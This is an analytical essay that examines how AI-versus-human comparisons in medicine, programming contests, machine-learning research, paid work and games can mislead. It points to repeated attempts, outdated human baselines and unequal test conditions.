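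The scoring is a bigger problem than the date. Graders gave points for each reasonable step an answer mentioned. Goh and colleagues warned that wrong answers lost no points, and that a model might score higher by writing more. They also warned against reading a score of 40% as a fail, because the list of creditable steps was meant to be exhaustive, so the physicians' 34% doesn't mean that they mismanaged two thirds of the cases.

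In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd gives the example of a question about unexplained weight loss that spreads 19 points over 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns the same single point as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. Physicians without AI spent an average of 11.5 minutes on a whole case, so they had little time to type out every item, whereas a model can do so in seconds. However, allenlimd is wrong that the physicians worked on different cases. They answered the same ones as the model, which removes one common source of error.

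GPT-4 also tends to write longer answers than physicians do, yet it scored only 42% on these cases, so length probably isn't the whole explanation either. Either o1-preview was much better than GPT-4, or the new graders were more generous, or both. The researchers could find out by having the new graders mark a sample of the old GPT-4 and physician answers, mixed in with o1-preview's.

Repeated attempts don't seem to have inflated the result. The preprint used one o1-preview response per case and reported a median of 86%. The *Science* article used three and reported 89%, with no sign that anyone kept only the best response. The adjusted lead fell only from 49.0 to 48.4 points, but its 95% interval became much narrower.

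### Smaller leads on the other reused scores

On the Landmark cases, o1-preview led physicians without AI by 20.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and the claim that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is too strong.

The physicians' scores come from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), who found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that GPT-4 led the physicians by a statistically clear 16 points on the same cases. They ran GPT-4 three times, while o1-preview answered each case only once, which may be one reason o1-preview's larger lead was less certain. More attempts would have benefited the AI in this experiment even if the researchers had averaged them all.

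On the NEJM Healer cases, o1-preview got full marks on a ten-point scale for explaining its reasoning in writing on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. But it was not significantly better than either group at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. Explaining one's reasoning is useful, but patients probably care more about the second skill.

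The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences are difficult cases published with the eventual diagnosis. On the full set of 143, o1-preview's first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78%. Counting the whole list gives credit for several attempts, much as pass@k does. But on the 101 cases with physicians' scores, o1-preview beat the physicians on the first suggestion as well as on the first ten, so longer lists can't be the only reason for its lead.

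The probability estimates are the oldest scores in the study. They come from *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), which asked practitioners how likely a disease was before and after a test. In one case, a 43-year-old woman with no risk factors had unusual chest pain and then a positive exercise stress test. The median estimate of her chance of cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart, was 70%, while the evidence suggested 2% to 11%.

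Practitioners may have become better at these estimates since 2019, because the COVID-19 pandemic drew public attention to interpreting tests. But their median estimate would have to fall by about 59 percentage points just to reach the top of the evidence range. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview estimated the probability after testing much better than people did in this case, but only modestly better than GPT-4 across all five cases. They collected 100 estimates per case from each model to show how much its answers varied, so the number of attempts gave the AI no obvious advantage.

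### The emergency-room experiment

The sixth experiment used a concurrent baseline. The researchers randomly selected patients who came to a Boston emergency department over two weeks and were then admitted to the hospital. They took the text of each record at three stages: when a nurse first assessed the patient (*triage*), after an emergency doctor had examined them, and on admission. The two attending physicians and o1 read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

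A program put all the lists into the same format, and two other physicians graded them without knowing who or what had written them. The graders also tried to guess the source, but one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
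| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases, and the two physicians were right in 42 and 38. On admission, o1 was right in only two more cases than the better physician. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the last.

The limit of five diagnoses kept the model from gaining much by writing a longer list, but a physician who listed only two still had fewer chances to be right.

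The main weakness is that there were only two physicians. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 points at each stage, and a third physician could have done better or worse than both. Both were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they worked from text without seeing the patient. The results show that o1 beat these two physicians at this task, but they don't establish how it compares with emergency doctors in general.

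Outside experts disagreed more about the study's publicity than about the experiment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary, partly because of its blind comparison on real cases. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected that the press release described the task as making emergency-room decisions, when the physicians and the model had only offered second opinions. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that all the patients came from one elite hospital and nobody had analysed which kinds of patients the model got wrong.

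### From "superhuman" to "performance"

Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word "superhuman" from the title between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint's abstract, they claimed "superhuman performance on general medical diagnostic and management reasoning". In the article, they instead conclude that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", which is a claim about tests rather than medicine as a whole.

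The wording changed because the preprint had claimed too much, not because the results were weaker. In the emergency-room experiment, the number of cases fell from 79 to 76, and o1's lead over the better physician at triage went from 11.4 points to 11.8. The preprint reported superhuman performance in every experiment, but for the case conferences it compared o1-preview only with other software. The article adds physicians' scores for those cases. It also acknowledges that the improvement over earlier models was not robust on the Landmark cases or on the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

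The finding that o1 gave better second opinions at triage than two physicians does not depend on reused scores. The claim about management depends on them completely, because the emergency-room experiment tested only diagnosis. The statement about most benchmarks depends mainly on them too.

### A larger test with new physicians

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) collected new human scores on many more cases. Their system, MIRA, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and uses o1-preview for planning. It interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment. The simulated patient is another language model that answers from a real patient's record.

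Physicians worked on 311 of MIRA's cases, with the same simulated patients and choice of tests. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, and four board-certified German physicians diagnosed 78.1%. The 311 cases covered only eight illnesses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

The first version of the paper compared MIRA with a weaker human baseline of six physicians, four of whom were residents, including one who had only just qualified. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the reviewers objected that this group couldn't represent experienced doctors, and Ferber and colleagues recruited the board-certified group in response. The first group had scored 71.1%, so changing the physicians reduced MIRA's lead from 16.7 points to 9.7. That seven-point difference is larger than many reported gaps between AI and doctors.

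Even the smaller lead is less certain than it looks. The p-value is about 0.0003, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, but this allows only for luck in the selection of cases. The four physicians divided the cases among themselves, so the human score also depends on which four took part. Suppose that accuracy varies between such physicians with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of four then has a standard error of 8/√4 = 4 points, and the standard error of the lead becomes

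√(2.7² + 4²) ≈ 4.8 points.

The 95% interval would run from just above zero to about 19 points.

The same conditions may also have been harder for people than for MIRA. MIRA and the physicians had to choose blood tests one by one from 246 options, without the ready-made panels common in hospitals. This is easy for software but tedious for a person. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records and the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%, so some of MIRA's lead may come from having more information. One reviewer argued that the task suited an AI agent better than a person.

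Other limitations affect how far the result applies to real patients. The simulated patients answered from summaries that doctors wrote after treatment, so they were probably more coherent than people in an emergency department. The records date from 2008 to 2019 and come from a dataset that researchers can request, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them. A language model graded the diagnoses, although a physician who didn't know their source agreed with its grades in 96.5% of 200 cases.

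### Physicians who edit AI answers, and physicians without references

Two designs from 2025 show how much the meaning of a physician's score depends on the working conditions. For HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI asked physicians to improve on answers from models released at different times. Each resulting score measures physicians working with a particular model.

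When physicians have edited a model's answers, the fairest comparison is with the same model's unedited answers, which shows whether the physicians improved them. Comparing the edited answers with those of a newer model would put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they started from worse drafts.

Adding a physician doesn't always raise a model's score. In the two trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians could consult GPT-4 as they liked. They averaged 43.0% on the management cases, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. On the Landmark cases, their median was 76%, and GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Because the combined score can be far below the model's own score, it isn't an upper limit on what physicians could achieve with better training or a better way of using the model.

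Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents to work through difficult cases. Microsoft compared it with physicians who worked without their usual resources, while MAI-DxO could combine several runs. Both conditions favour MAI-DxO, and comparing each physician with a single run would be fairer.

The effect of taking away references is harder to estimate. The trials by Goh and colleagues don't measure it, because everyone in them had references and only access to GPT-4 differed. To measure it, someone would have to test physicians on Microsoft's cases with their normal tools.

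Later work has focused more on cost than on the human baseline. Ferber and colleagues note that Microsoft's system improved cost efficiency as well as accuracy, and they suggest adding a similar cost-tracking agent to MIRA. They also describe an assistant from OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health that gives doctors suggestions during routine primary care. Studies of assistants used in this way can test whether AI improves care, which a comparison of test scores can't establish.

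### Delay can make AI look worse

Medical studies take so long to publish that the models they test are often out of date when the results appear. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, more than 19 months before the *Science* article and 21 months before the paper on MIRA. *Science* received the article in June 2025 and accepted it in February 2026. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that newer models such as o3 had replaced o1-preview, and expect those models to do at least as well.

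The delay therefore biases readers' impressions against AI, as in the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited. The study by Brodeur and colleagues gives some idea of how much a change of model can matter. GPT-4 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of 70 case conferences, and o1-preview did so in 88.6%.

Later gains could be smaller, especially on tests where the score is already close to 100%. On the Landmark cases, o1-preview could improve by only three points. o1 has more room to improve at triage, where it missed a third of the diagnoses, but some of those records may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the illness.

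Delay matters most where the AI and the physicians had close scores. At admission, o1 led the better physician by 2.7 points, and a newer model could easily have a larger lead. This near-tie is weak evidence of whether AI and physicians are equal now. Physicians can also use newer models, so the published figures don't establish either side's score in 2026.

### Which medical claims hold up

Repeated attempts probably caused negligible error in the main results of Brodeur and colleagues and of Ferber and colleagues, since neither team reports selecting the best run. The age of the human scores can't have affected the emergency-room experiment or the test of MIRA, because both teams recruited new physicians. On the management cases, unaided physicians would need to have improved by at least 38 points since the earlier study to erase the model's lead, which is very unlikely. On the Landmark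 cases, the model's lead is uncertain even if physicians' performance hasn't changed.

The evidence still supports the claim that language models from 2024 could diagnose from written records at least as well as the small groups of physicians tested alongside them, and often better. The management result probably has the direction of the difference right, but it is a poor guide to the size until the same graders score both the models and the physicians and deduct points for unnecessary or harmful steps. None of these experiments shows "superhuman" performance in medicine as a whole.

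## Programming contests, machine-learning research and paid work

Programming contests avoid two problems found in medical studies. A computer checks the answers, so graders can't favor people or AI, and every contest produces new human scores on new problems. Contests also limit how many answers a contestant may submit, which makes it unusually easy to measure how much extra attempts help.

### A gold medal that depended on the submission limit

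The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students with six problems, each divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) explains that the score on each subtask is the highest that any of those submissions achieved. The rules therefore count every contestant's best result from up to 50 attempts, as measured by actual score.

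OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model specialised for this contest, competed in 2024 under the same limit and wrote 10,000 programs for each problem. The company's report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), shows how much the score depended on what the system could submit.

| Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50, picked at random | 156 |
| 50, picked by the system | 213 |
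| 10,000 | 362.14 |

Under the contest's rules, OpenAI's system scored 213 and finished at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions, it would have passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI published both results and labelled them clearly. Only the first can be compared with the students' scores, because no student could submit 10,000 programs.

The table also shows how well the system selected its best programs. Its selections scored 57 points more than programs drawn at random. Perfect selection would have gained about 206 points, since 50 submissions are more than enough to cover every subtask of a problem, so the system achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

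OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a site where programmers compete. The o1-ioi model outperformed 93% of competitors without any special selection, 96% after discarding programs that failed the public example tests, and 98% with its full selection method. Human contestants can run the example tests too, so the gain from 93% to 96% is fair.

These results are now out of date. OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same 2024 problems. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for gold within the submission limit.

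### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants under the same time limit and 50-submission limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. OpenAI used several general-purpose models together and did not train a model specifically for the contest.

In the same year, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 on the first attempt and that an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Google's Gemini solved 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

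The ICPC discourages guessing by adding 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission on a problem it later solves, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues explain in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). If the ninth submission was correct, the eight before it would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's time. But time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, and no student team solved all 12.

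The models' conditions were close to the students' but not identical. Willison notes that Gemini worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students, and that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. A bigger difference is that the three students on a team have to share one computer.

#### Beating the top contestant

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA ran their own system, Ultra-CC, on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, as an unofficial entry. It scored 535.4 points, above the gold-medal cutoff of 361.12. The top student of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The team knows of no earlier case of an AI system outscoring the best human contestant on an IOI problem set.

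The team made only one live run, so the result can't come from picking the best of several. It later ran a simpler version of the system five times, and the scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest is just below the score of Xu, the top contestant, so the system would probably beat him in most runs but not all. The comparison also favours the human side far more than the AI, because it sets the best of nearly 400 people against a single AI run.

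Both sides had the same submission limit, but in practice they didn't get the same number of attempts. With three problems in five hours, a student would have to submit a program every two minutes to use the full allowance. Ultra-CC could write up to 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 NVIDIA processors. It submitted ten at a time and used the scores from each round to improve the next. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

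Their tests on the 2025 problems show how much an AI's score depends on the number of submissions allowed. An earlier version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points with one submission per problem, 343.9 with ten and 502.0 with 50. It passed the gold line of 438.3 only after 30 submissions per problem. It also used its submissions much better than o1-ioi had. Submitting 200 programs without selection or feedback would have scored 505, only slightly more than 50 well-chosen ones.

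A cap on submissions doesn't limit how many programs a system writes before submitting. On the same 2025 problems, the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) scored 439.28, one point above the gold line, when it could write up to 2,000 programs per subtask. It could reach 507.66 with up to 5,000. A medal claim therefore needs to include both the number of programs written and the number submitted.

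### Anthropic's hiring test

In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), Anthropic announced that its new model had scored higher than any human candidate on a take-home test for performance engineers, who make software run faster. The model had the same two-hour limit as the candidates. According to a footnote, it made several attempts in parallel, and a selection method chose among them. In ordinary use without a time limit, the model only matched the best candidate.

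The parallel attempts therefore allowed the model to beat the best candidate rather than only match them. The test asks for a program that runs in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. According to figures Anthropic published later, an ordinary session with Opus 4.5 got down to 1,790 steps, about the same as the best human result in two hours. The system with parallel attempts got down to 1,579 steps in two hours, 12% fewer than the ordinary session.

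Selecting the best version was legitimate because the simulator counts steps during the work, for candidates as well as for the model, so nobody needs an answer key to choose. A fair objection is that a candidate can't work on many versions at once.

The human scores came from people working with a series of older AI models, because Anthropic had used the test since early 2024 and let candidates use AI tools. Anthropic had also changed the starting code and cut the time from four hours to two after an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, outperformed most applicants, so "any candidate ever" may include people who worked under different rules. Anyone who took the test after the announcement could have asked Opus 4.5 for help or submitted its answer.

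Anthropic stopped using the test. Its designer, Tristan Hume, explained in *Designing AI-Resistant Technical Evaluations* (January 2026) that its results no longer distinguished the strongest candidates from the model. Hume replaced the test with more unusual puzzles, and Anthropic released the old one to the public. At that time, the best human result without a time limit was still well ahead of the model's.

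### Contests that finished years ago

Live contests are rare, so researchers often test AI on old ones and calculate where it would have placed. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this with 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard.

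In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when any of eight attempts could count. If the competitions had all been equally hard for it, eight attempts would have won medals in about 77%, so most of the extra attempts went into competitions where it had little chance of a medal. Reaching the higher figure also requires picking the winning attempt by its final score. Kaggle teams usually choose two final entries, and the better one counts, so the fairest AI figure would lie between the figures for one attempt and eight, and much closer to the figure for one.

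The age of the leaderboards gives the AI an advantage. Some of these competitions date from the early 2010s, and one, on detecting insults in online comments, took place years before pretrained language models existed. A competitor today could download such a model and probably beat most of the original entries in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that newer knowledge and tools make the older competitions easier. To estimate the effect, people would have to enter the old competitions again with current tools.

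*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard than a bronze medal by comparing agents with Kaggle's first-place scores on ten MLE-bench tasks. Its agent beat first place on Spaceship Titanic, a beginners' competition, with an accuracy of 0.836 against 0.828. It lost on a task that involved predicting material properties, with an error of 0.064 against 0.051. Comparing an agent with the winner favours people, but each run consisted of many experiments, and the paper averages the best score from each of three runs. If the agent could see that same score during its search, its lead of 0.008 on Spaceship Titanic could be partly luck.

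Juneja and colleagues also used 12 tasks from another benchmark, MLGym, and took the best published result as the human score. In MLGym's version of Kaggle's Titanic task, where the aim is to predict which passengers survived, the human score is 0.830 and the four AI methods scored between 0.944 and 0.984. Even the simplest method beat the human score by more than 11 points, so the first thing to check is whether the human and AI scores come from the same test data.

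#### Why a rating can flatter an AI

On ALE-Bench's old programming contests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked much higher by contest rating (top 11.8%) than by average performance (top 22.3%). The rating hardly penalises low results, so people have no reason to avoid a contest that might go badly. This helped o4-mini-high, which had a few excellent results and many mediocre ones. According to Imajuku and colleagues, its performance was at least 2,400 in 5.0% of contests, compared with 4.0% for people with similar ratings, but it reached 1,600 in only 32.5%, compared with 56.2%. On the second measure, it was closer to people rated between 1,600 and 1,700 than to people near its own rating of 2,104.

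Every contest is another chance at a high result, so the rating also depends on how many contests someone enters. On a ten-problem version of the benchmark, o4-mini-high's rating fell by more than 700 points to 1,386, which put it in the top 48.2%. Its average performance fell only from 1,520 to 1,411, which put it in the top 31.2%. The ten problems are relatively hard, but that can't explain why the rating fell so much more than the average. The rating made the model look better than its average did with 40 contests, but worse with ten.

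Age is a smaller problem here than in MLE-bench, since the oldest contest is from 2021. Imajuku and colleagues warn that newer algorithms could help the AI. They also replayed the contests on slightly faster computers, but the rankings barely changed when they reran some of the original solutions.

Other conditions favoured people. Contestants could watch a live leaderboard that the AI didn't have, and in the long contests they had one or two weeks, while the AI had four hours. o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 in the short contests, which last about four hours, and 1,307 in the long ones. People averaged about 1,250 in both. The model's lead was much larger when both sides had about the same time, although it could write many more programs in that time.

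### Giving both sides the same budget

Researchers can fix the total time instead of the number of attempts, and let each side divide it up. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation METR, did this with seven problems in machine-learning research. The human scores came from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. An agent with an eight-hour budget could make one long attempt or, for instance, keep the best of sixteen half-hour attempts. For the experts, a 32-hour budget meant taking the best of four eight-hour attempts.

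Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the total time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Experts probably spend much of the first two hours reading the code and setting up. The agents of 2024 started quickly but soon stopped improving, so more time helped them less.

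Giving AI and people equal time favours AI when the time limit is short, because an agent can write and test code much faster than a person. When the limit is long, counting only the best attempt may favour people. Four experts probably differ from one another more than four runs of the same model do, so picking the best of four raises the human score more.

#### Equal computing time in TasteVal

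*TasteVal* (October 2026) fixes the computing time for experiments. On each of its eight research tasks, experts and AI models direct the same coding agent, with 40 hours on one processor and up to 120 hours overall. The main measure is the computing time the experts need to reach a score, divided by the time a model needs. If the experts need 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model gets a 2.

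Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which made it clearly more efficient than the experts. Its finished work was only a little better than theirs. On a scale where a very simple solution counts as 0 and the experts' best as 1, it scored 1.14 (interval 1.01 to 1.31).

Opus 5.5 was ahead of the human baseline even though the choice of baseline favours people. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best human attempt counted, whereas each model's score is an average over six runs per task. With 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three tried each one. If three experts were equally good, the best of their attempts would typically be 0.85 standard deviations above their mean.

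The choice of budget also affects the comparison, because computing time for experiments is only part of the cost. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. Someone with the money for one expert run could therefore pay for 32 runs of the model and keep the one that scored best on the validation data, which researchers can see while they work.

Clear, fast scoring probably favours the AI. In a separate test on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's measure fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when it didn't know how its results would be scored. The experts could see the scoring, so 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 compares with people, but nobody has measured how much worse the experts would do without it.

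The published intervals are also too narrow, because they account for the choice of tasks and variation between the model's runs but treat the experts' scores as fixed. With about three experts per task, a different group could easily have set a higher or lower standard.

Experts overtook the models in RE-Bench when both had a larger budget, but *TasteVal* found no clear sign that this would happen in its own comparison. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still found a better solution, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5. The finding that people win at long budgets was true of the agents of 2024, but it would be a mistake to apply it to current ones.

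### Paid work

A computer can score contest problems and research tasks, but not most paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, that professionals have already completed for pay. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and the best agents now do far better.

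The index compares each new agent with the same work by professionals, so its results become less and less informative about what a client could get from a freelancer today.

The index also doesn't show how a second professional would score. Each project comes with one finished piece of work, and failed or rejected human attempts aren't included. Suppose that a new freelancer is as good as the original one and that judges see no difference on 20% of projects. The new freelancer should win half of the remaining 80%, so judges would rate the new work at least as good on 60% of projects. An agent that scored 60% would match a professional, although readers might think it was 40 points short. Until someone tests new freelancers in the same way, we don't know which score means parity.

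#### Twelve accountants and twenty AI attempts

Mercor, which supplies experts and benchmarks to AI developers, collected new human scores for a study of accounting (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience, worked through four month-end tasks. They had to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They averaged about 37% without AI. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

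All 20 attempts were published, so the result is not a lucky one selected from many. The 20 perfect scores are also evidence of reliability. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, they rule out a success rate below 86% at the 95% confidence level. Each task presumably had only five attempts, which rule out only rates below 55% for that task. The study covers four tasks, and even a perfect record on them does not show how the model would do on others.

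The human scores are recent, but the tasks and the scoring are a problem. Mercor originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail, and the tasks became harder as the models improved. They contain requirements that are easy to overlook, and one missed figure could lead to a very low score. The people who wrote the tasks expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from one with more experience, so the 37% doesn't mean that these accountants were bad at their jobs. They also couldn't ask colleagues or draw on knowledge of the company, as they normally would.

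The model faced the same traps, so these conditions don't invalidate its lead, but the 63-point margin applies to an unusually unforgiving kind of task. Barton similarly says that the tasks test detailed instruction-following and searching through files, which AI does best, and leave out work such as talking to clients.

The study also can't show how accountants perform with AI. Mercor had planned to measure this, but the model's score was already perfect, so a person couldn't improve it. The cost comparison also leaves out accountants working with AI. Opus 5 cost $0.21 per requirement met and the accountants cost $10.35, about 49 times as much, but an accountant who checks the model's work would cost something in between.

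### Which claims survive

The claim about the 2026 IOI is the strongest, because the human scores come from the same contest and the average of five later runs is also higher than the top student's score. However, the claim applies to a system with hundreds of processors, and nobody has tested what Ultra-CC would score with only as many submissions as a student typically makes.

Anthropic's claim about its hiring test held only when the model made parallel attempts, and only against past candidates working under a two-hour limit. We can't estimate how much the age of those human scores skews the comparison without scores from people who had newer tools, and the company has retired the test. MLE-bench has the same weakness because it awards medals using old Kaggle leaderboards, so its medal rates are better evidence of progress between AI systems than of how those systems compare with today's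 competitors.

*TasteVal* compares Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt, which makes the model's lead look smaller than it would against a typical expert. The claim that the model designs experiments more efficiently than these experts therefore holds for tasks with clear scoring. Mercor's result also holds for unaided accountants on its four tasks, because neither repeated attempts nor old scores could produce a gap that large. But the result is too narrow to support the study's subtitle, "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants".

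## Games and puzzles

Researchers who train AI to play Atari video games have compared it with the same human scores since 2015. The scores come from a professional games tester who had about two hours to practise each game. DeepMind used them as the human standard for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games from the screen images and the game score.

### The Atari tester

A good score is about 20 in Pong and many thousands in Space Invaders, so researchers convert the scores to a common scale. As Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains, random button-pressing counts as 0% and the tester's score as 100%:

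normalised score = 100 × (AI's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reused the tester's scores to measure an improved version of DQN, and reported that the original DQN's median human-normalized score over the 49 games was 93.5%. This scale became standard, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the same human scores.

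Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the world records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a site that tracks high scores. The median record was about 4,400% on a scale where the tester's score is 100%, so an agent can score many times higher than the tester and still be far behind the best human players.

In Space Invaders, for example, random play scores 136, the tester scored 1,669 and the record is 621,535. An agent called Rainbow-IQN, which Toromanoff and colleagues built, scored 7,385. Its normalised score depends on which human score goes into the formula:

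- with the tester's score, 100 × (7,385 − 136) ÷ (1,669 − 136) = 473%,
- with the world record, 100 × (7,385 − 136) ÷ (621,535 − 136) = 1.2%.

The tester's skill also varied a lot between games. The tester got 85% of the way from random play to the highest possible score in Pong, but scored only 17,668 in Video Pinball, where random play scores 15,721 and the record is over 89 million. Every 1,950 points or so in Video Pinball therefore adds another 100% to an agent's score relative to the tester. One such game can dominate the mean across all games, so the median is safer.

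Rainbow, one of the best agents in 2019, had a median score of about 200% on the tester's scale. On the record scale its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Even the 4.2% was partly due to lenient testing. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which among other things made it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, the median fell to 2.6%. They also objected to the common practice of reporting the best version of an agent from training, which is best-of-n with selection by true score. They instead reported the average score over 100 consecutive games.

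Comparing agents with the world record favours people, because the record is the best result from a huge number of attempts by dedicated players. Record holders may also have played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, the number of games in which Rainbow-IQN beat the record rose from one to four. In three games it was still scoring after 100 hours. Its median score relative to the record was still only 3.1%, so the time limit explains little of the gap in most games.

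In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games in the standard Atari set, and its developers described this as superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) called such claims misleading because the tester was far worse than the best human player. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported an agent that averaged 10,078% on the tester's scale and beat the human world record in 24 of the 57 games. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this agent averaged 76.67% on the record scale, and no other agent had reached 80%.

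The age of the tester's scores probably matters little here, because the games haven't changed and someone with two hours' practice today would probably play about as well. The problem is that "human level" came to mean the score of one person with two hours' practice, and neither that score nor the record shows how well a regular player would do.

### Whether Go players have improved

Human baselines in Go can become outdated because professionals have studied the programs that beat them. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. The baseline was current then, since the two played each other, but anyone who cites the match now is comparing AI with a player from 2016.

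*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) measured how professional Go play changed from 1950 to 2021, using more than 5.8 million moves. For each move, the researchers used a Go program much stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. If the player's move led to a 48% chance and the program's to 51%, for instance, the player gave up three percentage points. The analysis simulated 58 billion game positions, or about 10,000 per move.

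Professionals began to make better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. The improvement was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it wasn't necessarily large. The timing fits with people learning from the programs, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the researchers say only that AI may have prompted the change.

One objection is that players have mostly copied the programs' opening moves. Professionals can memorise good openings because every game starts from an empty board, but later positions are usually new, and memory helps much less there. A player who copied the first 20 moves and then played as before would still make better decisions on average.

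The researchers also found that moves nobody had played before became more common after AI arrived, and that these new moves became associated with better decisions. This doesn't establish that players were thinking independently, because a move taken from an AI program also counts as new the first time a professional plays it. Comparing the improvement in openings with the improvement later in the game would be a better test. Using an AI program to judge moves is also a problem, because players who imitate AI will tend to be rated highly even on moves where the program is wrong.

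Scores from before 2016 probably understate how well professionals play now, even if the better moves are copied, because a memorised opening still helps to win games. If the moves are copied, though, the old scores could still be about right for a test made up of positions from the middle of the game. In either case, the improvement is unlikely to change the verdict that the best programs are stronger, since they have a very large lead in ordinary play.

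### When people get to try again

Practice against a particular program can also help by revealing its weaknesses. OpenAI tested this with Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In 2017, OpenAI's first Dota bot beat some of the best professionals in one-against-one games. At an event that year, visitors played over 1,000 games against the bot and could use any means to beat it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each side into chasing the player around the map.

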